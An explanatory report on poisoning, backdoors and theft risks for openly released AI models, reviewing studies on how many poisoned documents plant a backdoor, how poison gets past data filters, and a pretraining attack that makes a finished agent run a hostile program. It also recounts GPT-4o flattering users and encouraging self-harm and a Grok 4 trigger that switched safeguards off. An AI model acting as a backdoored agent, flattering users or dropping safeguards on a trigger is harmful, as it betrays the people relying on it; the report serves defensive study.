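# Data provenance and defences against poisoning and theft in openly released AI models

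## What does open release change about protecting a model?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. These parameters, or weights, are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V4 are open-weight models. Anthropic and Google instead keep the weights of Claude and Gemini on servers they control and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets users send requests and receive answers.

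A downloaded model is a file on somebody else's computer, which changes how it can be protected. Whoever runs the file wants to know whether it is the one the maker trained, whether anybody added harmful data to the training set, and whether the maker had the right to use the data. Much of this depends on data provenance, meaning where the training data came from, who made it, under what terms, and what happened to it before training. The maker worries about model theft, which includes taking weights without permission, copying a model by collecting its outputs, and reusing an open model in breach of its licence.

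### From a web page to a stranger's computer

The owner of a small website can put anything on its page about bicycle repair, and so can a commenter, an intruder, or anyone who buys the domain after it lapses. If one of them adds text to make a future model behave as they want, that is data poisoning. A common aim is to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger, so the model still passes ordinary tests. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an outsider does not know whether or when anyone will collect the page, though a few poisoned documents can be enough.

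The page enters the supply chain when a crawler copies it. Common Crawl, a foundation that gives away archives of the public web, released an archive of 2.2 billion pages in November 2026. Its August archive covered 33.1 million registered domains and came with a public index of addresses, as Paris, Nagel and colleagues report in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), so anyone can check whether the bicycle page is in it. The index shows that the crawler fetched something from that address that month, but not who wrote the text. An archived copy stays fixed, but some developers publish their dataset only as a list of web addresses, which lets a later owner of a site change what the next person to download the dataset receives.

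The next step is curation, which is unusually well documented for Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2025. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 104 Common Crawl archives containing 252.6 billion documents. Filters for length, odd symbols, repetition, spam and language cut these to 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, and selection by topic and estimated quality left 3.15 billion in the final mix. About one captured document in eighty survived, but a page's real chance was better because repeated captures of the same page count separately. Where the pipeline found near-identical pages, it kept the one with the latest crawl date, so the surviving bicycle page may be somebody else's altered copy. Pages with the best quality scores could appear up to seven times.

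An employee who can edit the filters can tamper at this point. Outsiders can check more than usual because the institute published its data and filtering code. But the code also lets a poisoner work out in advance what the filters will let through.

Training software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. This first, very large round is called pretraining. For Olmo 3 it covered as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, and about three quarters of the mix came from web pages. Nothing in the finished file corresponds to the bicycle page in any readable way. An insider could still interfere by changing which documents the program loads, or their order. An outsider with the data and code could in principle repeat the run, but training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024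 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Even then, the weights would not be identical, and cheaper proofs of training do not yet work for the largest models.

In post-training, which follows base training, developers train the model further on much smaller sets of example answers, comparisons and graded exercises to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Most developers draw these sets from private sources, so a poisoner usually needs inside access. Poisoning can also reach a model through the outputs of other models. Olmo 3 used reasoning traces generated by Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ, among others, as early as the late stages of its base training. Those models' own training data are not public, and a model trained on another's outputs can inherit its traits. Even a complete list of Olmo 3's training documents would therefore omit some of the data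 that may have influenced it.

In an open release, the maker uploads the weights to a model hub, usually Hugging Face, which holds more than two million models. An attacker can then alter the weights directly, without touching the training data, and upload the result under a name that looks like the original. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes, calls this model poisoning, to distinguish it from data poisoning. Downloaders can defend well against doctored copies by comparing the download's hash with the maker's. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes, so a mismatch exposes the tampering. This check can't detect poison that was added before the maker computed the hash.

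Finally, a stranger fine-tunes the model, training it further on a small dataset of their own. They may publish a whole new set of weights or only an adapter, a small file that loads alongside the original. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a malicious adapter can change behaviour without modifying the base weights. The base model's hash would therefore still match. Model repositories can also include program code that runs when someone loads the model.

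Models derived from other open models account for a large share of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of Hugging Face downloads to fine-tuned models, 16% to models with extra pretraining and 4% to compressed versions; 7% of downloads were of models that had been through at least two rounds of modification. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) arranges 1.86 million Hugging Face models into family trees, but it can link a model to its parent only if the uploader declared one. Uploaders disclosed the training datasets for only 14% of the 159,000 models in an analysis cited by *When Models Meet Users* (2026).

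Developers who reuse open models may not check where they came from. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched open-source software for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one project and traced 419 fine-tuned descendants. They also identified recurring patterns in how code from 817 repositories loads these models, and found no step that verified the model's origin in any of those patterns. Many of the flags concern files that can run hostile code when loaded, rather than poisoned training. The study therefore measures careless reuse, not successful backdoors, although a backdoored model would spread in the same way.

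### Levels of openness

What the maker releases determines how much of this chain an outsider can inspect. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and training records. Fully open models are a minority of open-weight models. The comparison below builds on one by Zingg and colleagues.

| What an outsider can do | API-only | Open weights, unpublished data | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
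| Examples | Claude, Gemini | Llama 4, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4 | Olmo 3, Pythia, Apertus 1.5 |
| Test the model's answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confirm which model is running | Only by clues in its behaviour | Yes, on their own machine | Yes, on their own machine |
| Examine and alter the weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Search the training data | No | No | Yes, where published |
| Read the training code | No | Rarely | Yes |
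| Confirm that the weights came from the stated data | No | No | Only roughly, by retraining parts |

Definitions of a fully transparent model vary. Zingg and colleagues require only that the maker publish a large share of the data, so they include Nvidia's Nemotron 3, although Nvidia lacks the rights to redistribute some of what it used. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) is stricter and excludes DR Tulu, a research agent released with weights, training data and code, because its developers built it on an open-weight model whose pretraining data are not fully available. The stricter rule is better for guarding against poisoning, because an attacker needs to poison only the data that are not available to search.

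### What the maker loses and outsiders gain

The maker of an AI model cannot undo an open release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models to show this. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. A maker can take the file down, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists as a way to slow a model's spread, but existing copies keep working. The maker also cannot see who runs those copies or for what purpose, and cannot force an update.

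Suppose the maker learns, a year after release, that text from the bicycle page gave the model a backdoor. It could withdraw an API-only model the same day, but with an open model it can only publish a warning and a replacement, then wait for users to switch. Honest users have a reason to switch because the backdoor harms them, whereas people who want a model without safeguards will keep a copy that lacks them. But users who run the model offline may never hear of the problem, and those who fine-tuned it may find that the replacement breaks their own version. The maker may not even have a sound replacement to offer, because quick repairs to a trained model are unreliable and retraining from scratch is expensive.

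In return, open release lets outsiders study the model without asking permission. They can measure the weights, watch the model's internal activity while it works on an input, and run as many tests as they can pay for. Much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of language models comes from work on open weights. A user who runs the model locally can also be sure that the provider has not quietly replaced it with another.

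Whether this access makes poisoning easier to find is disputed. Zingg and colleagues conclude that publishing data and weights does not meaningfully help in detecting poisoned models. They reject the analogy with open-source software, where more readers find more bugs. Programmers write software to be readable, and anyone can rebuild a program from its source and compare the result bit by bit with the released version, but nobody can read weights like source code, and the training data are too vast to inspect closely. Their conclusion seems too strong, because in their own review they report that some detectors that use the weights succeed, though these are weakest on poisoning that has no trigger. Their narrower point, that users of even a fully open model must trust the developer's word that the weights came from the published data, is hard to rebut.

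### Integrity, confidentiality and lawful origin

Discussions of "securing" a model often conflate three aims. Integrity means nobody has changed the model or the data behind it secretly or without authority. Confidentiality means nobody has taken what the maker wanted to keep private, especially the weights. Lawful origin means the maker had the right to use the training data as it did.

Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that AI security work has concentrated on confidentiality and neglected integrity. A company can guard its weights perfectly and still train on poisoned web pages. He describes a similar incident involving xAI, which trained Grok 4 on data from the social network X. Posts there were full of one security researcher's prompts for defeating safeguards, and after training, a short reference to that researcher was enough to switch the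 model's safeguards off. No one needed access to xAI's systems, and by Banerjee's account no one had intended an attack. This is a single anecdote about a closed model, but it shows why the absence of theft is no evidence that a model is uncompromised.

Lawful origin is also independent of the other two. A licence check doesn't show whether a file has been tampered with, since a properly licensed document can contain poison and a pirated book can match its author's text word for word.

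Open release affects each aim differently. The developer deliberately gives up the confidentiality of the released weights, so theft of an open model mostly means passing it off as one's own or ignoring its licence. Unreleased models and private data are still worth stealing in the ordinary sense. Protecting integrity now involves verifying every downloaded copy as well as guarding the developer's servers. Outsiders can check lawful origin only if the developer also publishes the training data. This brings the aims into conflict, because publishing a dataset gives copyright holders proof that the developer used their work, which a closed developer never has to supply. Zingg and colleagues report that this legal exposure has already led developers to publish less training data, and outsiders cannot search the withheld datasets for poison.

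## How much poisoned data does it take to change a model?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models of up to 13 billion parameters. Researchers used to measure a poisoning attack by its poison rate, the percentage of the training data that the attacker controls. One pretraining experiment from 2024 set it at 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so if attackers needed a fixed percentage, the largest models would take the most documents to poison. The largest model in the 2025 study trained on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that would have been 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study.

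Training on those 250 documents made the model produce gibberish when triggered, and nobody then tried to turn it into an assistant. A year later, other researchers used poisoned pretraining data to make a finished AI agent run a hostile command. That attack worked reliably only with roughly half a million documents. The amount of poisoned data needed depends heavily on the attacker's goal and on how much training follows.

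### Getting poison into the data

Most early work on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed two ways an attacker could change datasets that people were using.

One way to poison a dataset is to buy lapsed domains that appear in datasets published only as lists of web addresses, mostly of images. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each of the ten datasets studied. To find out whether anyone still downloaded from these lists, the researchers bought six lapsed domains per dataset, returned an error message to every visitor and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

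They also simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The model gave a chosen image the attacker's label 60% of the time. A second version of the attack, which aimed to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

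The second route is Wikipedia. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and the snapshot process reaches each article at a predictable time. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even after volunteers revert it on the site. Without making any edits themselves, Carlini and colleagues estimated from the public edit history that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles and between 0.95% and 25.3% of articles in other languages, depending on the language. Bans and limits on rapid editing would lower these figures in practice. Souly and colleagues estimated that the poisoned English articles would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset, which is still well above the 0.1% that earlier experiments assumed.

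Carlini and colleagues proposed defending against swapped images by publishing a hash of every item with the list, so that the download program can discard anything that doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets adopted this, and the researchers added the check to the most popular download program. The check stops the attack completely, but it also discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hash. Websites had innocently resized or re-encoded most of the rest. A looser hash that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image to match it.

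For Wikipedia, they suggested delaying each snapshot and applying the corrections trusted editors make in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither remedy helps much with the open web, because nobody holds a trusted original of a page like the bicycle page from the previous section, and no volunteers check it for bad edits.

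### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research found makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each set, and trained each combination three times from different random starting points.

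The researchers chose a harmless behaviour to plant, in which the model writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They scored the output by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, which is very high for random words. They counted an attack as successful if adding the trigger to 300 test prompts raised the average perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500, where the final increases in perplexity were above 200.

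The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack was no weaker on the largest model, although the poisoned share of its data was more than twenty times smaller. In each run, the backdoor began to work after the model had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

To check that this was not specific to gibberish, the team resumed training Pythia, a fully open model, from its published checkpoints (saved copies of the weights from partway through training). The trigger made the 6.9-billion-parameter version switch from English to German. The team varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on. The attack needed more poisoned samples when the team packed many of them into the same batch,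 the group of examples used for one update to the weights. The team suspects that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn a backdoor.

Later clean training weakened these backdoors, though how much depended on what the training contained. Over at least 1,700 further steps of ordinary pretraining, the German backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that varied with how the team had mixed in the poison. The team could not explain this pattern. In one test, the extra training also stopped the model from reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which makes the backdoor less likely to be discovered by accident.

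Targeted training reduced the attack success rate (the share of triggered prompts on which the planted behaviour appears) much more. When the team fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia on German questions with English answers, the rate fell almost to zero. On a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo that they had poisoned through fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut it to below 30%. But these examples opposed the exact behaviour the team had planted. Developers can train against dangers they expect, such as compliance with harmful requests, but not against a behaviour that nobody has thought of. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) also found that backdoors in larger models could survive safety training.

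The team did not post-train the 72 gibberish models, so the 250-document figure describes raw text predictors rather than the assistants that people use.

### A backdoor in a finished agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, extended the experiment to a working agent. They built models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3, and trained each from scratch on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, of which 0.1% was poison. That is about 100 million tokens, or some 500,000 documents if each was as long as those in their smaller runs. They then post-trained each model on clean data until it could operate a computer by typing commands. The attacker's goal was to make this agent download and run a hostile program.

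The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to slip into something the agent reads, such as a web page or a support ticket. The other was a kind of file path that would occur naturally on the victim's own machines, so the attacker would not need to do anything once the model was in use. Against the 4-billion-parameter agent, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts with the file path and 10.5% with the rare string.

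For both figures, a prompt counts as a success if the hostile command appears in at least one of 32 attempts. The rates for a single attempt are much lower.

| Model size | Ordinary trigger, at least one hit in 32 | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, at least one hit in 32 | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
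| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues defend the 32-attempt measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for a company that wants to know whether an attack on a widely used agent will ever succeed. The single-attempt rate is the better measure of the odds for one task, and at 50.9% it is already alarming.

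The gap between the two measures also shows that hits cluster in certain prompts. If every attempt with the rare string had an independent 1.8% chance of a hit, about 44% of prompts would produce at least one in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. Results also varied widely between repeat runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter agent with the ordinary trigger, the three runs ranged from 24% to 84%.

Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor, and its first stage, training on example answers, made it far more visible. For the largest model and the ordinary trigger, the success rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after that stage. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase to format, since the pretrained model had not yet learned how an agent issues commands. The two later stages barely changed the rate.

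The control runs make a coincidence very unlikely. Models trained without poison never produced the hostile command, even when given a trigger. The poisoned agents never produced it on a standard set of command-line tasks, and produced it in at most 0.06% of samples when the researchers removed the trigger from the attack prompts. On general tests, the poisoned models scored within one percentage point of the clean ones at every size, so ordinary tests would give a buyer no reason for suspicion.

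The form of the documents mattered as much as their number. Documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose, gave the 92.7% result, while documents that imitated an agent's conversations gave 3.2% at the same poison rate. This makes filtering the data harder, because ordinary prose has no distinctive format to search for.

The researchers then reduced the amount of poison for the largest model and the rare trigger. Their lowest rate in that series was 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The researchers' texts were shorter, about 200 tokens each, so there were 2,500 of them. After post-training, the trigger produced at least one hit on 1.4% of prompts, and 0.07% of all attempts were hits. The same tasks without the trigger produced no hits, so a trace of the backdoor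 probably survived, but a single run can't establish much more than that.

A similar quantity of text therefore produced a reliable backdoor in a raw model and almost no backdoor in a finished agent. The two experiments differ in the behaviour, the later training and the scoring method, so comparing them can't show which of these caused the different results. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents in five runs, covering all three sizes, and every run scored zero. Those documents held only about an eighth as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250, so this does not contradict the earlier result, but it does show that 250 documents is not a general threshold.

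### Count or percentage?

Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half, one or two times the usual amount of clean text. At each model size, the amount of clean text made little difference to the attack. This is the best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters, rather than their share of the data. Comparisons across model sizes are harder to interpret. A larger model sees more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example. If the same number of poisoned examples works at every size, it could be because these two effects cancel out.

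Clean text may matter so little here because a rare trigger appears nowhere in ordinary pages, so adding more of them does not contradict what the model learns about the trigger from the poisoned documents. If so, the percentage of poisoned data should matter when the poison concerns something that clean text also covers. For instance, a false claim about a common medicine has to compete with accurate pages about the same drug. *Phantom Transfer*, a study of a different attack, found that the percentage does matter.

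The agent experiments with smaller doses fit neither rule well. The rows below are for the rare trigger, and each is a single run.

| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poison rate (share of tokens) | At least one hit in 32, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
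| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

The same 50,000 poisoned documents gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. The highest success rate did not come from the run with the highest poison rate or from the largest model. It was also higher than the 4.0% average that the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached with ten times as many poisoned documents in a larger training set. Much of this variation may be chance, because each row is a single run and repeated runs elsewhere in the study differed widely. Nobody has yet shown that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough to create a backdoor that survives agent training.

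Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, do treat the percentage as the main variable, but they measured a different kind of harm. They asked how much worse a poisoned model becomes at predicting ordinary, clean text. In their experiments on models similar to Olmo, the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed

Δ ≈ Cεᵃ

where ε is the poison rate, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

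This is odd because the simplest theory predicts an exponent of 2. Suppose the clean model sits at the bottom of a smooth valley whose height is the model's error. A little poison shifts the model sideways by a distance proportional to ε. Near the bottom, the error rises with the square of that distance, so it grows as ε². Halder and colleagues prove that only whole-number powers can appear whenever the problem is smooth in this way.

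Damage grows as a fractional power of the poison rate in a simplified model with two added properties: rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information, and the learner caps the influence of any single example. A looser cap keeps more of that information but gives poison more influence, so the best cap depends on the poison rate. If q describes how quickly examples become rarer as they get more extreme, the exponent is q/(q+2) when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of training samples, and 2 − 2/q when there are many samples per feature. For q = 4, the exponents are about 0.67 and 1.5, so halving the poison rate would cut the damage by 37% in the first case and 65% in the second.

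Both the count and the percentage appear in this model. If D samples are spread over P features and a fraction ε of the samples is poisoned, the poisoned count is εD and each feature receives εD/P poisoned samples on average. When most features receive only a few samples, it matters whether any poison reaches a given feature. When every feature receives many, the clean and poisoned samples average out, so their ratio matters. This fits the idea that clean data dilutes poison on a common topic but not poison tied to a rare trigger. But the theory predicts the loss of general quality, not the success of a backdoor, so it doesn't resolve the dispute. A defender still can't rule out rare triggers just because the poison rate in a very large dataset is tiny.

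### Poison added during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning sets are small, so a few dozen poisoned examples can be a large share of the total. To separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share, Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

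Researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, and the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest. In a curve fitted to the results, the number needed grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, though the researchers warn that other formulas might fit as well.

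The details of the training matter more than the amount of clean data. Lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. When all of Llama's poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards cut the attack success rate to nearly zero. That is encouraging for developers who fine-tune a suspect model at length, but many people who adapt open models use far less data.

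Larger models seem to learn from poisoned data faster. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, and the poisoned sets included 25 to 100 malicious ones. These examples taught the models to answer harmful requests, to be biased against a politician, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year. After five passes through the data, larger models had learned significantly more of the harmful answers (p = 0.001) and of the political bias (p = 0.022).

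The insecure-code poison, the only true backdoor of the three, showed the same tendency, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.129). Google's Gemma 2 showed the opposite pattern, as its larger versions appeared less susceptible. Leaving out Gemma 2 makes the backdoor trend significant, but dropping a model family after seeing its results gives weak support for a general rule. Because every dataset was the same size, this study can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their percentage.

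Open-weight models also have the least outside protection during fine-tuning. OpenAI's moderation system blocked some of Bowen and colleagues' poisoned versions of GPT-4o, although they got past it by disguising the harmful examples. Nobody runs even that check when a user fine-tunes a downloaded model on a dataset from a public hub.

Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), security researchers at Microsoft, explain in *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. The consequence is the same as in Hu and colleagues' experiment, but the attacker's task is easier because a developer who downloads a ready-made dataset or checkpoint brings the poison in directly. The attacker doesn't have to get thousands of pages through a web crawl.

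### Attacks outside the laboratory

All the success rates above come from models that researchers poisoned themselves. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, from planted text to a finished assistant. Hu and colleagues carried their attack through to a finished agent, but they put the poison into text that had already been through web filters. Neither experiment tested whether a crawler would have collected the poisoned documents or the filters would have let them through.

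Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks by searching for domains that had changed both their owner and their images since the original dataset came out. In the 2018 dataset they found one match, which belonged to a domain reseller showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, using copies from as late as August 2022. The search covered only images on lapsed domains, so it would have missed a poisoned text page or a well-timed Wikipedia edit.

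The Grok 4 incident from the previous section is closer to a real case, but it was apparently an accident. An attacker who plants a backdoor would keep the trigger secret, so the lack of a confirmed attack in these studies is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

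## Can poisoned data be filtered out before training?

Developers already discard nearly all the web text they collect, so most poisoned pages never reach a model. But no standard filter tests for poison, so developers discard poisoned pages for the same reasons as any others, such as odd formatting or the wrong language. Detectors built to find poison tend to catch only text that looks strange. A few defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but they are impractical for pretraining.

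### What the standard filters catch

Olmo 3's curation pipeline processes web pages in this order:

| Step | What it removes | Share removed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Menus, layout and program code around the text | Not measured in documents | Comments, which are usually plain text |
| Rules and a language classifier | Spam and adult sites, very short pages, gibberish, heavy repetition, pages not in English | 85% of documents | Fluent English on an ordinary site |
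| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 67% of the remaining documents | Copies with small changes |
| Near-duplicate removal | Pages that differ only in details such as footers | 23% of the remaining documents | One comment repeated on many different pages |
| Repeated-passage removal | Long passages that recur across pages | 14% of the remaining text | Short passages |
| Quality classifier | Pages that score low for their topic | Varies by topic | False claims in good prose |

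The quality classifier is a small statistical program that scores how closely a page resembles a set of good examples. For Olmo 3, the good examples included answers to questions from an online forum and conversations with chatbots, while the bad ones were ordinary web pages. A page that reads like a helpful answer therefore tends to score well even if it is wrong.

Some website owners who object to AI training now serve deliberate errors to crawlers, so researchers can test filters on real material. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 2,000 responses from one such service, Poison Fountain, through rebuilt versions of four public data pipelines. Annotators found broken logic, misused software functions or similar faults in 66.5% of a sample of the code. The rebuilt filters for StarCoder2, a family of open coding models, passed 93.6% of the code, compared with 95.0%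 of ordinary files from GitHub. StarCoder2's developers took their data from code repositories, so this result matters only if somebody uploads the faulty code to one.

Filters from three public web datasets passed very different shares of the service's poisoned prose. C4's filters passed 50.8%, FineWeb's 13.0% and DCLM's 0.1%. Most of the rejected pages broke the same rule, which requires most words to contain a letter. Real technical documentation broke that rule even more often, and only 0.3% of it passed FineWeb's filters. Used alone, DCLM's quality classifier passed 42.6% of the poisoned prose but only 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl.

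In tests by Zhang and colleagues, whether a page passed FineWeb's filters depended far more on its format than its content. When they filled pages with meaningless machine-generated text, one superficial format change raised the share that passed from 16.4% to 91.9%. They also tested poisoned data from three published attacks, which passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for matching clean data.

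A little of this material has already reached a training set. Common Crawl archived 564 distinct documents from such tools in the first half of 2026. The researchers also searched more than 443 million documents in the FineWeb training set and found one page from 2025, which was nonsense meant to waste crawlers' time. They didn't train any models on this material, so its effect is unknown.

### The odds for a planted comment

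Anyone who can comment on the bicycle page can add text to it without owning the site. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would end up in a training set. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

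Researchers checked 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive and found comment sections on 3.4%. To avoid posting on real sites, they replaced existing comments in the archived copies with their own short texts, and 71.9% of these survived text extraction. They then applied the filters used for Olmo 3. The rule-based filters passed 28.8% of the pages, the language filters passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained, leaving 5.5% overall, and deduplication made no difference.

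0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the measured stages support 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final set, as in Souly and colleagues' experiment, would have to try to poison roughly 190,000 pages, which could be done with automated commenting.

The figure of 190,000 pages overstates the attacker's work, because most of those pages have no comment section. An attacker who skipped them would need to post on only about 6,300 pages. But the estimate doesn't account for moderators and spam filters, since the researchers replaced comments that were already on the page. In a separate count, they found that only 23% of pages with comment sections let people post without an account.

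The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment were also much longer than typical comments. They averaged about 1,700 tokens, while Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. Matching the total amount of poisoned text would take about 8,400 surviving comments, which would require about six million attempts on pages chosen at random, or about 210,000 on pages with comment sections. Nobody has tested whether the number of documents or the amount of text matters more here.

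The comment's wording made little difference to whether it survived filtering. Pages with their natural comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones. The researchers also had a language model revise the comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly increase survival. The filters score the whole page, so a short comment's survival depends mostly on the article above it.

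A fairly simple fix may therefore be to separate comments from the main text during extraction, then either drop them or filter them separately. Dropping them would lose a lot of useful discussion. Graf and colleagues also suggest marking down pages that let anyone comment, and comparing successive captures of a page to see what visitors have added.

Advertisements proved unworkable as a way to poison training data. The researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in archived pages, and 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders that a browser would fill later. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements appeared inside separate frames whose contents do not become part of the page's text. About 5.6% of the advertising units contained text, but it was all Google's automatic topic links and stray program code, none of it written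 by an advertiser.

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which also damages many backdoors. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite at least 250 poisoned pages for each of four attacks. Random characters survived on 1.2% of pages and word-for-word repetition on 1.0%. In the attack meant to defeat a model's safeguards, the harmful content survived on 70.0% of pages but the trigger on only 6.7%. Plain claims that one company was better than another survived on 65.3%. Rewriting therefore protects somewhat against rare triggers but much less against propaganda.

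### Do the surviving comments change a model?

Graf and colleagues measured the effect of such propaganda by training models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing claims that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to two sentences that differed only in which company they praised. Clean models gave the higher probability to the sentence praising the attacker's company a little over half the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that figure, before and after clean instruction tuning (training on example conversations). The poison rates are shares of training tokens.

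| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before tuning, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

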